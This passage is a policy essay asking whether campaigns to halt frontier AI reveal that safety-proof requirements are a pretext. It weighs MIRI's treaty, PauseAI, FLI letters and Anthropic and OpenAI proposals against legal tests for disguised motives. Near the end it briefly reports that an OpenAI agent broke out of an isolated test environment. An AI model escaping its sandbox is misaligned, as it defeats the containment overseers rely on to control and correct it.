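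A balanced committee helps only if officials listen to it. In November 2020 the FDA asked outside advisers whether one clinical trial was good evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. If a panel's vote were binding, the voting rule would matter as much as the membership. A few members with extreme estimates would have little influence under majority voting, but the most worried member could block approval if it had to be unanimous.

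Ball prefers private supervisors, an idea he worked on with the nonprofit Fathom. The government would charter and audit several competing organisations, which would inspect the frontier companies. He told 80,000 Hours that he would borrow from banking, where supervisors can tell a bank that something needs attention even when the bank has broken no rule. He was only about 65% to 70% happy with the idea. Competing inspectors would be harder for an interest group to capture than a single regulator, but they would also be unelected.

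*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes instead that a citizens' assembly decide the pace of development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. Citizens are well placed to judge how much danger is worth accepting in return for medical progress, since this depends on values, but they would still need experts to tell them how dangerous a particular system was.

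Elected lawmakers can also write the standard themselves. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% within five years, although the industry insisted that it lacked the technology. Officials and Congress postponed the deadline several times, but most new cars met the limits by the early 1980s. Because Congress had set the limits, the EPA only had to test whether cars met them. Congress could likewise set a maximum failure rate for an AI filter and leave the testing to officials. But if it set a limit on the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the officials who estimated that chance would still be making most of the decision.

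## Whether open calls to halt AI show the safety demand is a pretext

Officials who have to estimate the chance of losing control could refuse every application, and some critics suspect that campaigners for safety requirements want that outcome. On this view, safety is a pretext and the real aim is to stop AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the *Statement on Superintelligence* as a "Stop AI" letter. One of the blog's readers argued that no technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever had the public support that the Statement demands, so the demand looked like "an excuse to just stomp on (publicly visible) AI in general".

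The suspicion rests on a short argument:

1. Prominent supporters of proof requirements also call for a halt to AI.
2. They expect every developer to fail the test.
3. Therefore safety is not their real reason.

### The campaigns for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff consulted Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the text, and did not mean to ban all AI research or any product already on sale.

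Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, want a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and governments would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The halt could last for decades. In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff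 edge in fog. The driver cannot see the edge but knows it is getting closer, and so should brake now.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed that the whole world stop training models stronger than GPT-4 until people can make them safe and put them under democratic control. The group says on its website that it wants to ban only more powerful general systems, not all AI, until people can build "provably safe" ones.

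Some prominent supporters of affirmative safety requirements do want a halt and expect developers to fail for now. Tegmark conceded as much to Ball about the top level of his scheme, and Scher and colleagues think that regulators know no more than companies do about aligning advanced AI. But other supporters never asked for a halt. Mowshowitz signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* but had declined to sign the 2023 letter. He complains that people have since used that letter to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they all wanted a pause. He also doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low risk instead of none.

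### Why a halt and a safety test can share one reason

Suppose an engineer finds cracks in a bridge and asks the city to close it until it passes an inspection, which the engineer expects it to fail. The belief that the bridge may collapse supports both the closure and the inspection. An accusation of pretext would be fair only if the engineer would still want the bridge closed after it had passed, perhaps to bring customers to a ferry the engineer owned.

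Biologists made a similar request in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Early the next year, at a conference at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ cites this as a model for the pause it proposes. The comparison is imperfect because Berg wanted to do such experiments himself, which gave him a strong reason to end the halt quickly that most campaigners against superintelligence lack.

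A call for a halt is evidence of a hidden motive only if people with hidden motives are more likely than sincere people to make one. Someone who sincerely thinks that nobody has measured the danger has good reason to call for a halt, while someone who wants to pass off a ban as a safety standard has a reason not to, because the call would reveal the plan. Suppose that half of sincere supporters would sign a letter asking for a halt, but only a quarter of insincere ones would. An observer who thought a supporter equally likely to be either should, on seeing the signature, lower the chance of insincerity from one in two to one in three.

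Advocates who openly call for a halt in one place can still be evasive in another. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI fundraising post, distinguishes the group's ultimate goal, that nobody should build superintelligent systems without knowing how to control them, from its "public ask", a pause on advanced general-purpose AI. The ask is more drastic than the goal, since it would also stop systems well short of superintelligence, so the difference does not suggest a hidden agenda. By contrast, a lobbyist who told donors that a bill would end frontier development, but told legislators that it merely required testing, would deserve suspicion. The reader who told Akash in 2023 to admit to wanting a ban was worried about that kind of evasion.

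### Motives and the merits of a rule

Even a proven motive would not settle whether a rule is good. In 2013 Texas required abortion clinics to meet the building standards for surgical centres, and their doctors to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. The state said the law protected women's health, while many of the law's supporters openly opposed abortion. About half of the state's 40 or so clinics closed as the admitting-privileges rule took effect. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down both requirements without ruling on the legislators' motives. It compared the benefits with the burdens and found almost no benefit to health. It noted that Texas let midwives deliver babies at home, although childbirth was 14 times as likely as abortion to kill the woman. The same evidence would have counted against the law even if every legislator had been sincere. In 2022 the Court ended the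 constitutional right on which the case depended, and Texas now bans most abortions explicitly.

Motives are more useful for predicting how officials will apply a vague rule. If Congress let an agency decide what counts as adequate evidence, developers could reasonably expect refusals if the president appointed a PauseAI organiser to run it, just as campaigners could expect approvals from a former AI executive.

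But supporters of a slowdown do not always write it into their laws. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois urged the leading laboratories to slow down together. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Yet their laws are about disclosure and do not require developers to prove anything before releasing a model.

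### How judges look for a disguise

Judges cannot observe motives, so they look for outward signs. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict imports to protect health, but the measure may not be a "disguised restriction on international trade". Australia had long barred imports of uncooked salmon because it said they might infect its own fish. Canada complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Australia.

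Several warning signs together suggested that Australia's ban on salmon imports was a disguised trade restriction. Australia admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which seemed at least as risky as the salmon. Its officials had listed ways disease might arrive without properly assessing how likely each was. A draft report in 1995 recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final report a year later recommended keeping the ban, and Australia did not adequately explain the change. The Appellate Body also said that a country may choose to accept no risk at all, so a very strict standard was not in itself a sign of disguise.

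American courts look at how an official arrived at a reason. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Records showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected his explanation, which it said "seems to have been contrived". The Court accepted that politics may influence officials and that they may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine one.

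These cases suggest four questions about anyone who supports a safety requirement for AI:

- Do they name evidence that would satisfy them?
- Would they accept a pass if a developer supplied that evidence?
- Do they treat comparable risks alike?
- Did they worry about safety before they wanted the restriction, or look for a reason afterwards?

### The campaigners' answers

The order of events is the strongest evidence that MIRI's safety demand is not a pretext. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded its predecessor in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and turned to safety when he concluded that such a system might not be friendly by default. The institute then spent many years on technical safety research before it turned mainly to policy. Unlike Ross, who reached a conclusion and then looked for a reason, Yudkowsky was worried about safety before he called for a halt, and that worry reversed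 his original aim.

MIRI is less definite about what evidence would justify ending a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they say the details remain open to debate. These conditions apply to the whole field, so no company could meet them with a good safety case for its own model. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment and the concentration of power. Critics could fairly compare this with Australia's change of mind about salmon, because a halt that began as protection against extinction might continue for the sake of jobs.

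Scher and colleagues argue that governments already strictly control dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, for instance in nuclear power. Their proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt narrow tools such as self-driving cars. They decided against requiring countries to destroy their AI chips, although a country that kept its chips could break the treaty quickly. People who simply wanted to get rid of AI would have little reason to take that risk.

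Their computing limit is harder to defend. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale, although the public has used R1 since January 2025 without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run at their limit would match one that needs 81 times as many operations today. The low limit is therefore a safety margin, though it would also stop many harmless models.

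PauseAI gives weaker answers. It does not explain what would make a system "provably safe", and it would stop the next models even though it thinks most of them probably won't threaten human existence. Scher's comparison with the cliff in fog is the best defence of this. PauseAI also wants AI to be under democratic control, which no test of a model could establish. In *Pause World*, Elmore expects that after a treaty people would ask how much AI they should build, not just how much they can. Passing a technical test would therefore not be enough for these campaigners. They have a reason besides safety, but they state it publicly.

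In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, while admitting in its FAQ that the measures it hoped for would take longer. By 2025 it wanted a prohibition with no fixed end, which supports critics who expect any temporary halt to grow. But the new demand covered only superintelligence, not the many models stronger than GPT-4 that companies had released in the meantime. Narrowing its target so much would be odd if the institute secretly wanted to stop all AI.

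The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which countries would pause AI only when government AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. The treaty's supporters would let development continue if the institutes found the risks acceptable, at least until the next assessment.

### Supporters who want limits but not a halt

Amodei considers AI dangerous but opposes a halt. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and they consider even 10% unacceptable. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, expects great benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. In *We Must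 Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. People who agree on the size of the danger can therefore still disagree about a halt, because they disagree about what rivals would do and how quickly research can reduce the risk.

The disguise tests raise a different doubt about Anthropic. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 framework, said that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while avoiding heavy-handed power. The draft bill that leaked in October required the government to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The two differ enough that a sceptic could ask which one Anthropic would lobby for. Anthropic answers that courts must guard against officials who abuse the power. That is a real concern, but it does not explain why the bar had to be so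 high.

Employees of the leading companies took a more modest position in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. As quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It also does not ask developers to prove anything, so it is not an affirmative safety requirement. The signatories wanted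 governments to develop the tools before anyone decided whether to use them. They did not specify what finding should trigger a slowdown, and without such a rule, an agency with these tools would have a great deal of discretion.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. He wanted further scaling to depend on developers showing that their systems remained safe and under human control, but he did not announce an immediate slowdown.

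On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards at each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

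OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, would bar a company at a threshold from going on until it had produced the required evidence. Critics call the same structure a ban when Tegmark proposes it. Yet Altman and Brockman run a company that builds AI, and they write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They name at least the subject of the first test and say in advance that passing it would unlock the next stage. Critics therefore cannot infer a secret wish to stop AI from the demand for proof alone.

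The more plausible suspicion about OpenAI is that its proposed limits would have no effect. The proposal does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If companies set the first threshold above every model they planned to build, they could carry on as before. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". In April, some critics had made a similar charge about the company's paper on industrial policy, regarding its ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). OpenAI can point to one action in its defence. In September, after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a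 time, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

### Critics who would reject any standard

The same questions apply to people who oppose safety requirements, and Ball answers them well. He has named rules he accepts, including SB 53 and checks on DNA orders, and he became more willing to regulate after OpenAI's o1 model changed his view of the danger. He also treats comparable cases alike, since he criticises FDA drug approval for many of the same reasons he opposes an FDA for AI.

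Some opponents of SB 1047 said its standard was impossible to meet, but their opposition eased only a little when Scott Wiener lowered it. If the standard had been their real objection, they should have become much less hostile. Many probably had other reasons, such as the cost of audits or the effect on open models. Those are legitimate, just as a campaigner may legitimately want democratic control as well as safety.

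OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government should make such rules. It can now show that it meant this by supporting a federal bill with a named regulator and a penalty, both of which its November proposal lacks.

Mowshowitz reports that Krishnan does not expect even human-level AI soon, which makes Krishnan's objection puzzling in another way. Someone with that view should expect a ban confined to superintelligence to have little effect for years. Krishnan could still fear, as Ball does, that officials would set the threshold too low and restrict ordinary AI. But that is a prediction about how officials would apply the rule, and the signatories could be sincere even if it came true.
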